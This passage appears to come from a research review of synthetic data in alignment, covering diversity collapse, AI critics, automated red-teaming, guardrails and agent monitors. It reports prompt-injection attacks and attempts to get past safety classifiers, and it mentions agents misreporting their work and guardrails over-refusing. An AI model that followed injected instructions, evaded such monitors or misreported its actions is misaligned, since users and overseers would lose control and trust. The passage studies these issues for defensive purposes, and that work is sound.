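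### Why answers become less varied

The human preference for typical answers, described earlier, can narrow a model's output without any AI judge. Zhang and colleagues estimated its strength, α, from 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had scored as equally correct. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model measuring how typical each response was and 0.65 with another. Both figures are based on the average log-probability per token, so they can't be used directly in the earlier formula for the optimal policy, which uses the log-probability of the whole response.

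Synthetic text from a single model may also narrow the range of the model trained on it, even without preference labels. Schaffelder and Gatt measured how well the original 8B Llama model could predict the output of its fine-tuned versions. The original model's own output had a perplexity of 1.30. Training on one model's answers lowered this to 1.26, while four models' answers raised it to 1.38 and human answers raised it to 2.68. Less predictable output isn't always more varied, but the single-source models were also worse than the multi-source ones at predicting new human text, which suggests a real loss of range.

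*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt varied in meaning for each of three versions of Olmo 3. The table shows changes in this variety as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Imitation | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
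| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Think was trained to imitate reasoning from only two models. Instruct started from Think as it was after that imitation stage and trained on data from more sources. It regained some variety, then lost much of it again in preference training. RL-Zero skipped both imitation and preference training and kept nearly all of its variety. No version was trained to imitate human answers, so this comparison alone can't show that synthetic text narrows output more than human text would.

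A model's answers can get better while becoming less varied. In creative writing, Think and Instruct beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, although their stories were much more alike.

Some of the lost variety can also be recovered by changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that the diversity score of a model's poems fell from 45% before alignment training to 21% after imitation training and 11% after DPO. When they asked the model for several poems with a probability for each, the score stayed around 30%. The Olmo study concluded that changes at the time of use can't fix the problem alone, but the only such change it tested was switching off the model's reasoning.

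Different companies' models also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical in meaning. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page. Training on one another's output could explain the similarity, but so could shared training data, and the study didn't test either.

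### How preference pairs go stale

As training changes a model, it may stop writing answers like those in its stored preference pairs. Suppose the pairs compare polite answers with rude ones. Once the model is reliably polite, it learns little from more of these pairs. If it has also become evasive, the pairs won't correct that, because none of them compares an evasive answer with a direct one.

DPO can hide this problem because its loss depends only on the stored answers. Suppose training changes the probabilities as follows.

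| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 10% | 5% |
| Rejected | 10% | 0.5% |
| All others | 80% | 94.5% |

The chosen answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so at β = 1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10. Yet the model gives the chosen answer half as often as before, and the lost probability has moved to answers that nobody labelled. The Olmo study cites work by Razin and colleagues on such shifts toward unintended outputs. A reward model has a similar weakness because it must score new answers unlike those it was trained on.

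Bhatia and colleagues' results fit this account, since DPO had less effect when the chosen answers were ones the model rarely gave. But those pairs differed in opinion, not in age. None of these experiments compared an old dataset with a recent one, so they don't test the seventh prediction.

### What repeated rounds do

Having the latest model write new answers keeps preference pairs current. The same model can also judge those answers, train on the ones it prefers and repeat the process. This removes the mismatch between the model and its data, but the model's small preferences can build up over the rounds.

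Suppose a model writes short answers with probability p and detailed answers otherwise. In each round it writes two answers per prompt, and when they differ, the judge picks the short one 60% of the time. If the model learns to imitate the winners exactly, the new share of short answers is

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6 = p + 0.2p(1 − p).

| Rounds | Share of short answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
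| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

This can happen even if the judge is right. If exactly 60% of people prefer short answers, the average user's chance of getting the kind they prefer rises from 50% to almost 60%, so the average score improves in every round, as it did when exaggerated labels turned a 70 to 30 split into 95 to 5. For the 40% who prefer long answers, the chance falls from 50% to about 1%.

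Fresh data can stop this process. If half the examples in each round came from people who write both kinds of answer equally often, the share of short answers would settle at 55%.

Keeping the earlier data may not be enough to preserve diversity. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated repeated training on simple statistical distributions, with a filter that favoured data close to a limited reference set. When each round added to the earlier data, the spread of one distribution stayed near its initial value of 2.0 without the filter but fell to about 0.24 with it. When each round replaced the old data and also used the filter, a small group in another distribution disappeared at sample sizes of 100 and 300.

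## Are AI-written critiques reliable on mistakes that occur naturally?

AI critics find many real mistakes, including some that people miss, but tests with planted mistakes tend to make them look better than they are. They also report faults that don't exist, usually more when they search harder. The fourth prediction, that critics miss more natural mistakes than planted ones, held in a controlled experiment with small models. Evidence from larger models mostly supports it too, but is less clean.

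### How developers make and use critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an early OpenAI study, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. The models learned to write critiques by imitating examples written by people. For instance, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game.

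A model can use a critique to revise its answer. In the study, this improved the summaries of the larger models but not the smaller ones. Critiques can also help human raters. People who saw eight model-written critiques of a summary reported about 50% more flaws than people who saw none. Critiques can also be used to train a judge. The reward model in *MM-RLHF* (2025) writes a critique of each response and then bases its score on that critique.

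The extra flaws that people reported could have been false ones suggested by the model. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a known flaw. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with AI help and 27% without it. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the help did not noticeably lower accuracy.

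If AI critics fail the way generators of synthetic health data do, they should do well on the kinds of mistakes in their training data, miss unusual ones, and report mistakes that aren't there.

### CriticGPT and bugs that people inserted

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. For most of its training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, and then CriticGPT.

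Inserting a bug makes critiques easier to rank, because the contractor knows what a good critique should find. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, even on natural bugs.

CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors who spent a median of 50 minutes on each review, and raters preferred its critiques of these bugs to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, which were ChatGPT errors that a rater had already noticed, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time.

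Someone had already caught each of the natural bugs, so they were easier for people, and CriticGPT was compared with stronger human critiques. The drop therefore doesn't show that CriticGPT found fewer of the natural bugs. Using only bugs that someone had caught also excluded any that everyone had overlooked.

Comparing CriticGPT with ordinary ChatGPT is more informative. The basic version of CriticGPT, without an added search step, had a larger advantage over ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, as the health-data comparison predicts. On natural bugs, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT. ChatGPT's additional training may partly explain this, since CriticGPT was more thorough and more accurate than a version of ChatGPT with similar training. This is the most direct evidence on rare faults,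 but it is limited because McAleese and colleagues give no detection rates by type of bug.

### Finding more faults and inventing more

A longer critique is more likely to mention a real bug, but also more likely to contain an invented problem or a nitpick (a trivial complaint). CriticGPT's search step controls this trade-off. It generates 28 candidate critiques and chooses the one with the highest value of

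reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised.

Raising k produces longer critiques, which identify more real faults but also contain more false ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training. A missed bug leaves bad code with a good rating, and an invented bug can give good code a bad rating.

On natural bugs, critiques by people working alone contained the fewest invented problems and nitpicks, and ChatGPT's contained the most. CriticGPT's contained fewer than ChatGPT's, but the researchers considered the rate quite high. People working with CriticGPT were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer problems, largely because they deleted some of its comments. Raters preferred these joint critiques to those by people working alone 60% of the time.

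*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) shows how large the trade-off can be with newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python programs, and other models reviewed them. The 110 defective programs had passed the tests the reviewers could see but failed hidden ones, so their bugs were natural and fairly subtle. Another 150 passed both sets of tests. A program counted as flagged if any review found a serious fault.

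| Reviews of each program | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eight, by GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 16% |
| Twenty, by three groups of models | 48% | 36% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are defective. Eight reviews per program would flag 30 of the defective programs and 144 of the 900 correct ones, so only 17% of the flagged programs would be defective. With twenty reviews per program, that share would fall to 13%.

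These figures may understate how well the reviewers perform. Three groups of models all missed the same 57 defects, but two AI raters judged that in 44 of these cases the task description didn't settle what the program should do, which would leave reviewers little basis for reporting a defect. In related tests on data and research reports, Dong also found that some of the supposedly clean items contained real defects, so some apparent false alarms were correct.

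Other false alarms are plainly the reviewer's fault. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct code with confident explanations based on requirements that were never stated or failures that were only speculative.

### Inserted mistakes as synthetic patients

An inserted mistake, like a synthetic patient, can look realistic and still reflect only what its author thought of. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of AI-written faulty programs for students' work, and on average they found the AI's errors more plausible than real ones. But two types of fault, in conditions and in boundary values, made up 68% of the AI's errors. The students' errors were more varied and often harder to classify.

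Planted mistakes can also be too easy. The first 100 errors written for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test using psychology papers, were so basic that models solved the benchmark at once. The replacements were subtler, and some involved deleting text. A high score on planted mistakes may therefore depend more on how they were planted than on the critic's ability.

The problem is older than AI critics. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) describes a program trained to detect where a programmer had used the wrong variable. It was almost perfect on artificial bugs, but its recall fell by 56% on real bugs from GitHub. When it was tested with a realistic amount of correct code added, only 3% of its warnings were right. Its artificial training bugs didn't look like real ones, and half of its training programs contained a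 bug, which is far more than in real code.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, ran the cleanest comparison of inserted and natural mistakes. They trained small models to solve four-digit multiplications and simple Sudoku puzzles step by step. In a fifth of the training examples, they inserted wrong steps, each followed by a statement that the step was wrong and then the correct step. They then gave the trained models partial solutions that ended in an error. Some of these errors came from the program that had inserted the training errors, and others were natural mistakes by a model trained only on correct solutions.

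| Model and task | Inserted mistakes recognised | Natural mistakes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even where Qwen still recognised most natural multiplication errors, it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the inserted ones.

For at least 95% of the natural errors tested, the insertion program produced exactly the same wrong step at least once in 10,000 tries, so missing types of error can't explain the multiplication results. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on their context in a way that inserted ones don't. Covering more types of error would therefore not be enough to fix the problem. A synthetic table can have a similar flaw, when every column looks right but the relationships between columns are wrong.

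These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones. The natural errors also came from a model with the same base as the critic, so the critic might have made the same mistakes.

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada et al., 2026) found a similar gap with a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. Its review system caught more than 70% of the contradictions planted in the main claims of AI papers. For papers withdrawn because of real errors, it raised a concern similar to the actual error in 26% of cases and identified the exact error in 16%. But most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning. The 70% figure also covers only the most serious contradictions, and counts one as caught if any of four reviews found it.

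None of these experiments matched natural and planted mistakes by how hard they were for people to spot, so none was a fair test of the fourth prediction.

### Do models find their own mistakes?

In Constitutional AI a model criticises its own answers, so it matters whether models judge their own work as strictly as other people's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 models the same planted errors in two ways, either in the user's message or as part of the model's own answer. Tsui defined the blind spot as

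1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error),

where accuracy is how often the model still reaches the right final answer. The average blind spot was 64.5%. A model that recovered from 80% of users' errors would thus recover from only 28% of identical errors in its own answer.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models could often correct themselves but didn't do so without the prompt. Tsui attributes this to common datasets for imitation training, which contain almost no examples of self-correction. Data written by reasoning models contain many. None of the 14 models was a reasoning model, so newer models may well do better.

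Natural mistakes were harder to catch. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. Mistakes that a model has already missed once are bound to be difficult for it, and it may not know the right answer. Still, a developer can't expect to solve the problem just by telling a model that someone else wrote the text.

OpenAI has since put an AI reviewer into everyday use, where the bugs occur naturally. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the same underlying model writes and reviews code. Code authors made changes after 46% of the reviewer's comments on fully AI-written work and 53% of those on human work. The reviewer also found a larger share of known bugs in human code. The gap is small, and a code change is only a rough sign that a comment was right, but the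 results are consistent with the model being slightly worse at catching its own mistakes.

### Rewarding critiques for being right

Reinforcement learning can train a critic on the mistakes that a model currently makes. *ExecuCritic* (2026) does this by training the critic alongside the model that writes the code. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewarded critiques that led to better corrections. Repeated rounds of critique and revision then produced relative improvements of up to 106% on difficult coding benchmarks. In *Critique-RL* (2025), final answers with a 3-billion-parameter model were on average 7 percentage points more accurate when the critic had learned by reinforcement than when it had learned by imitation.

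The choice of reward matters. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic to grade mathematical proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, with the reward

1 − |critic's grade − expert's grade|.

If an expert gave a proof 0.5, a critic that also gave 0.5 earned the full reward even if the flaw it described did not exist. The team therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real, and multiplied the reward by that model's score. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades remained as accurate as before. The gain may be overstated, because the second model's scores were used both to set the reward and to measure the improvement. But the finished system, which used such critiques to improve its proofs, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

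Filtering critiques by their verdicts does not ensure that their content is sound. *Critique to Verify* (2025) kept only AI-written critiques that correctly judged whether an answer was right, but in a manual check of 30, only about four in five had sound content. *RealCritic* (2025) instead judges a critique by the correction it leads to. Human preference is not a reliable substitute for this test, because *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) found that preferred critiques did not necessarily produce better revisions.

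### When a critique can be checked

If a critic reports that a program crashes on an empty list, a developer can check by running the program, but no one can check a synthetic patient record this way. Developers can also check a critique of a summary against the original text. Trębacz and colleagues found that letting a reviewer run code and read the whole codebase helped it catch more critical faults and raise fewer false alarms.

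Such checks find only the errors they were designed to find. Dong tested software that compared the numbers in research reports with their sources. It flagged all 49 reports with inconsistent numbers, but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared in the report, the results file and the log. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. Tests can likewise confirm a bug that a critic reports, but code that passes them may still contain bugs that the critic missed.

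No such check exists for many alignment tasks, such as judging whether a refusal was overcautious or whether advice gave the right weight to competing values.

CriticGPT provides a little evidence from outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which involved no code. When it reported a problem, a person who read the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. However, the 24% figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and some raters may have believed critiques that described faults that weren't there.

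## Does AI-generated red-teaming data cover what people do?

AI-generated red-teaming data can cover the kinds of misuse that a developer knows to ask for, sometimes more evenly than human-written data. It is less reliable for kinds of misuse that nobody has named, and for languages and users the developer didn't have in mind. This gives some support to the fifth prediction, that AI-written prompts miss some kinds of attack people use. But a proper test would train models on equal numbers of AI-written and human-written prompts, and none of the studies below did this.

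### Why rewarding success narrows the data

A generator of red-teaming prompts usually earns a reward when a prompt makes the target model misbehave. Suppose it writes ten kinds of prompt equally often. One kind works 30% of the time and the other nine work 20% of the time. If the generator learns to imitate its successful prompts in each round, the ratio of the best kind to all the others after n rounds is

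(0.30/0.20)ⁿ × 1/9.

| Rounds | Share of the best kind | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 46% | 25% |
| 10 | 86% | 29% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 30% |

The success rate rises in every round while nine of the ten kinds of attack almost disappear. GANs drop rare kinds of record because the discriminator doesn't detect that they are missing. Here, the reward itself drives the narrowing because it counts every repeat of a successful attack, even though a developer needs to learn about each weakness only once.

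Automated red-teaming can produce a narrow range of attacks. *Diversity seeking techniques for red teaming large language model* reports that generators trained to write effective prompts converge on a single output. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods had rarely produced attacks that were both varied and successful. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that OpenAI's automated red-teamer often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it trained against a single defending model.

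One remedy is to stop rewarding prompts that the generator has already found. Beutel and colleagues instead have a model list varied goals first. A third approach trains the attacker and the defender together. Once the defender resists the kind of prompt the attacker uses most, the attacker has to find another. *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk on this method, reports that it produced more varied attacks than training the attacker alone. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many different defenders, so that no single kind of attack would work on all of them.

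These methods make the generator's prompts differ from one another. They don't necessarily make them more like the prompts people write.

### Measuring coverage

The coverage of a red-teaming dataset is the share of people's misuse attempts that belong to kinds found in the dataset. Calculating it requires a sample of what people do, because the generated data alone can't show how common each kind is among people's attempts.

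Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 generated prompts into kinds and finds only five kinds that appear exactly once. Under a standard estimate from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance that the generator's next prompt is of a new kind is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. By this estimate, the sample covers nearly all of what the generator produces, but the estimate doesn't measure coverage of what people try. If 15% of people's attempts are of kinds the generator never produces, the prompts can cover at most 85% of attempts, even if the developer generates another million.

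Human-written data have gaps too. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) started from a public collection of 6,105 prompts that people had written to test image generators. The prompts looked harmless but led to unsafe images. Only 3,748 were distinct, and the largest of the four harm categories was eight times the size of the smallest.

The researchers picked 250 prompts from each category. Four language models rewrote each of these 1,000 prompts using seven strategies that the researchers had drawn from the human writers' notes. The resulting 27,650 prompts caused unsafe images about as often as the human-written ones.

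The number of places mentioned rose from 58 to 535. Entropy, which also depends on how evenly the prompts are spread over those places, rose from 5.28 to 7.48. An entropy of H corresponds to 2ᴴ equally common places, so the effective number of places rose from about 39 to about 179.

Part of this increase is unsurprising, because the new set is nearly 28 times as large and changing the location was one of the seven strategies. The models therefore added variety along a dimension the researchers had chosen, which is little evidence of variety along dimensions they hadn't thought of. The models also refused to rewrite some especially sensitive prompts, leaving the set 350 short of its target. The shortfall is only about 1%, but the missing prompts are among those that matter most for safety.

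Quaye and colleagues also tried giving the models only a human prompt or only a strategy. They found that using both gave more consistent and comprehensive coverage than either alone, so the human material still contributed something.

### Users outside the test

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) compares this problem to the exclusion of women from clinical trials. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early trials. Those trials could be sound for the men who took part and still provide little evidence about doses or side effects in women. Similarly, a red-teaming benchmark covers a list of harms, languages and settings fixed in advance. An automated attacker can search that list faster than people can, but more searching won't reveal that something is missing from it.

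The comparison is limited because regulators knew they were excluding women and could correct the omission whenever they chose, while a developer may not know which users or harms are missing. Gaikwad's other medical example, the pulse oximeter, is closer. Manufacturers calibrated these devices, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. The devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones, and remained in use for decades.

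Gaikwad also ran a small test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 75 harmful requests from a public benchmark. A small safety model labelled none of the 75 English responses unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 responses (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The reported probability of a difference this large arising by chance is about 0.1%, but that calculation treats the 375 responses as independent when they answer the same 75 requests in five translations. No native speakers checked the responses.

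The test shows that English results can be misleading, but it doesn't rule out using automation to help, since software produced the translated prompts. Once someone has named a missing language, a model can generate data in it, even if the translations lose slang and local references. Noticing what is missing is harder, and Gaikwad argues that it usually takes someone who knows the setting.

### Defending against attacks written by people

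The strongest evidence against the fifth prediction comes from OpenAI. GPT-Red mainly produces prompt injections, which are instructions placed in material such as a web page or email to make a model act against its user's wishes. OpenAI used these attacks to train GPT-5.6 and then tested it on a 2025 collection of attacks written by people. Wallace and colleagues report that the model resisted all of them. The automatic grader counted one attack as successful, but a human check found that this was a grading error.

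This shows that a model trained on generated attacks can resist human ones very well. It doesn't test the prediction directly, because OpenAI didn't train a similar model on the same number of human attacks, and GPT-5.6 had much other training. The human attacks were also written before GPT-5.6 existed, so nobody had adapted them to it.

GPT-5.6 did worse on some material that OpenAI had held out of training, including whole types of task and GPT-Red's strongest attacks. It resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case.

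GPT-Red is also much better than people at finding attacks within a fixed set of scenarios. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the system found a working attack on an older model in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Because the scenarios were set in advance, this comparison doesn't measure the discovery of new kinds of misuse. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI is leaving some areas where GPT-Red is weak, such as longer conversations, to human testers.

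### Guardrails on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

A guardrail is a separate model that checks prompts or responses and blocks unsafe ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The smallest gap in accuracy between the two sets was 6.5 percentage points, for a guardrail that was right only about half the time on either set.

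Part of the gap comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, and a guardrail that lets nearly everything through gets harmless prompts right. The totals in the study make it possible to compare harmful prompts only:

| Guardrail | Reported gap | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57 points | about 90% | 29–36% |
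| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26 points | about 22% | 19–27% |

These figures are ranges because the study doesn't report how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guardrail classified correctly. Qwen3Guard's gap remains, but LlamaGuard's nearly disappears because LlamaGuard caught few harmful prompts of either type.

Qwen3Guard's gap may have arisen because the public prompts were in its training data, or because the new prompts were harder. Young wrote the new prompts to test particular weaknesses, so they aren't a representative sample of what people do. The study didn't separate guardrails by how much of their training data came from models, so it doesn't show whether synthetic data caused the gap.

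*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) isolates the effect of synthetic data better because it trains guardrails on nothing else. Each guardrail enforces one policy, such as never revealing where an employee is. A language model lists the ways cases can vary and writes examples close to the line between allowed and forbidden. Other models then debate whether each label is right, and the method revises or discards any examples they can't agree on. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, before and after this training.

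| Policy | Human-curated test | Synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Handling repeated messages | 52% → 96% | 60% → 93% |
| Protecting employees' locations | 70% → 87% | 85% → 98% |
| Checking an AI system's plan | 52% → 93% | 53% → 98% |
| Health regulations | 80% → 89% | 91% → 99% |

After training, the guardrail's accuracy on the location and health policies was about ten points lower on the human-curated cases than on the synthetic ones, probably because the human-curated cases are harder rather than because the guardrail had learned artifacts of the synthetic data. The untrained model had similar or larger gaps, and training raised accuracy by about the same amount on both sets.

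This is good evidence that purely synthetic training can work for a narrow rule. However, most of the test cases were ordinary conversations and documents, not attempts by determined people to get around the guardrail. Mazza and Levi work at Plurai, the company that developed the method.

### Refusals on real traffic

Guardrails trained on generated data can also block too much, because the harmless examples in their training may not resemble ordinary use. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, guardrails introduced in 2025, were trained on synthetic data generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the next version, which protects mainly against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original refused 0.38% of real traffic. When Anthropic ran the new version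 on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05%.

These figures include correct refusals as well as false ones. When misuse is rare, most refusals can be mistakes even if the refusal rate is very low. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is dangerous and both versions refuse every such exchange. Out of a million exchanges, the original would refuse 3,800, including the 100 dangerous ones, so 97% of its refusals would be mistakes. The new version would refuse 500, and 80% of those refusals would be mistakes.

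The improvement seems to come from changes to how the classifiers work rather than from better coverage in the training data, which Anthropic generated in much the same way. The new version evaluates each answer together with the question, uses a check that takes little compute to decide which exchanges need closer review, and uses the protected model's internal activity. A developer can therefore reduce some of the harm from imperfect synthetic data without replacing the data.

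### Adding rare cases on purpose

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the best example of generated data covering rare cases. It presents a monitor that reads each action an AI agent proposes and decides whether to allow it, ask a question or stop it. Existing records of agents' work contained few examples of some violations, such as an agent misreporting what it had done.

The researchers classified violations by the rule broken, the agent's error, the resulting harm and the source of the problem. They looked for categories with too few examples and for cases the monitor got wrong. GPT-5.6 then wrote new trajectories, step-by-step records of an agent's work, to address both. Of the 512 unsafe trajectories it added, 328 targeted the monitor's errors and 184 rare categories.

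Each unsafe trajectory is paired with a harmless one that is identical up to the decisive step, where one detail differs, such as whether the agent has permission to share a file. The monitor then has to learn which detail makes the action unsafe, whereas without the harmless version it could learn to flag an agent whenever it handles files.

The additions increased the share of reporting faults among unsafe trajectories 7.9-fold and the share of errors in tracking a task's state 3.6-fold. These figures describe the training data, so they don't show that the monitor got better at catching such faults.

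Detection did improve overall. Gu and colleagues trained the monitor with and without the added trajectories and report that it did better on every measure with them, missing fewer violations and interrupting less harmless work. None of the generated trajectories were in the test set, so the monitor wasn't simply recognising GPT-5.6's writing from training.

But overall scores can't show whether the rare categories improved, so the gain could equally have come from common violations. Some of the gain may also come from having more data, since the 1,024 added trajectories are about a third of those in the last training stage.

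*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) used generation to cover new formats instead of new violations. It had a model rewrite 1,000 publicly available safety cases as conversations and as records of agents' work, then trained a small guardrail on all the versions. The guardrail's F1 score, which balances missed violations against false alarms on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by an average of 45 points on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies. Its performance on ordinary prompts and responses hardly changed.

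### What a list of categories leaves out

Both projects succeeded because the researchers could describe what was missing. If a violation occurs once in 1,000 trajectories, finding 50 examples by random sampling takes about 50,000 trajectories. A developer who can describe the violation can ask a language model to generate 50.

Naming a category doesn't guarantee that the data will cover it. Gu and colleagues' list included environmental harm and violations caused by a faulty policy, yet both were still almost absent after three rounds of generation. Combinations of categories are even harder to cover, because the list's 12 kinds of broken rule, 10 kinds of error, 10 kinds of harm and 8 sources can be combined in 9,600 ways. Many of these combinations make no sense, but 512 unsafe trajectories can cover at most about 5% of the total.

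A violation that fits none of the categories is harder to find, because its absence doesn't leave a gap in any of them. Checking the monitor's errors only partly solves this, since Gu and colleagues looked for those errors in the training data they already had. As with planted bugs, a generated example of a rare violation reflects how the generator models that violation, and may be simpler than a real one.

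### When people adapt to the safeguard

A released health dataset becomes outdated as medicine changes. People who misuse AI change their methods when a safeguard stops them, whereas patients don't develop a different illness because a model has learned to recognise the old one. Suppose 80% of misuse attempts are of kind A and 20% are of kind B, and a safeguard blocks 95% of A and 40% of B.

| What people do | Attempts blocked |
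|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 84% |
| Half of those using A switch to B | 62% |
| Everyone using A switches to B | 40% |

A test on stored prompts would show 84% in all three cases. The better the safeguard stops A, the more reason people have to switch, so a successful safeguard can make its own test data unrepresentative.

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers had held up well in earlier testing, but Cunningham and colleagues describe two new types of attack that got past them. Testers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in the new design, 2 in 226,000 compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one, but chance could explain the difference. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions from the final system.

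Stored attacks can also become too easy for newer models. OpenAI reports that one class of attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. A test set of such attacks would reveal little about the newer model. This fits the seventh prediction, that fixed datasets become less useful, though the evidence is about test data and doesn't compare old and new training sets.

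*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) argues that when developers attack a fixed model and then patch it, the attacker specialises in outdated weaknesses and the defender is always behind. Training both together keeps the data current. But the defender then adapts to a simulated attacker, and people may change their methods in other ways.

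Reports of real misuse can correct for this, but they have gaps too. Gaikwad points out that databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news. Faster patching therefore does little for people whose problems don't reach those databases.

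## Which remedies from synthetic health data carry over?

Most remedies carry over, but they correct average errors better than errors about small groups. A developer can use a modest random sample of human labels to correct an AI judge or check a finished model, much as a hospital can use its real records. But a random sample contains few people from any small group, so developers have to look for those groups deliberately. The remedies also fail where people can't tell which answer is better.

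### Shifting synthetic data towards the real result

A hospital can correct a generator's error in a particular result before releasing the data. *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene et al., 2024) describes a way to do this without retraining the generator. Suppose the real patients have a mean age of 62, but a million rows from the generator have a mean of 60.5. The hospital adds 1.5 years to every synthetic age. This removes the generator's error in the mean, though the mean of any one release will still differ slightly from 62 by chance.

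For a treatment effect, the hospital shifts the outcomes instead. It uses the real patients to estimate the amount b by which the generator understates the effect, then changes each synthetic patient's outcome y to

y + b × (t − expected t).

Here t is 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones, and "expected t" is the generator's probability of treatment for a patient with the same characteristics. The gap between treated and untreated patients with the same characteristics therefore changes by exactly b. The analyst still has to multiply the margin of error by the usual √(1 + m/n).

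Decruyenaere and colleagues tested this on simulated patients. The table shows the factor by which the typical error shrank when the number of real patients rose from 50 to 5,000, based on the rates they estimated. With real data, the error would shrink by a factor of ten.

| Generator and estimate | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|
| CTGAN, mean age | 1.0 | 10 |
| TVAE, mean age | 2.6 | 8.7 |
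| CTGAN, effect of therapy | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| TVAE, effect of therapy | 1.5 | 8.3 |

After the shift, 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, except that intervals for the effect of therapy still missed it too often when CTGAN generated the data.

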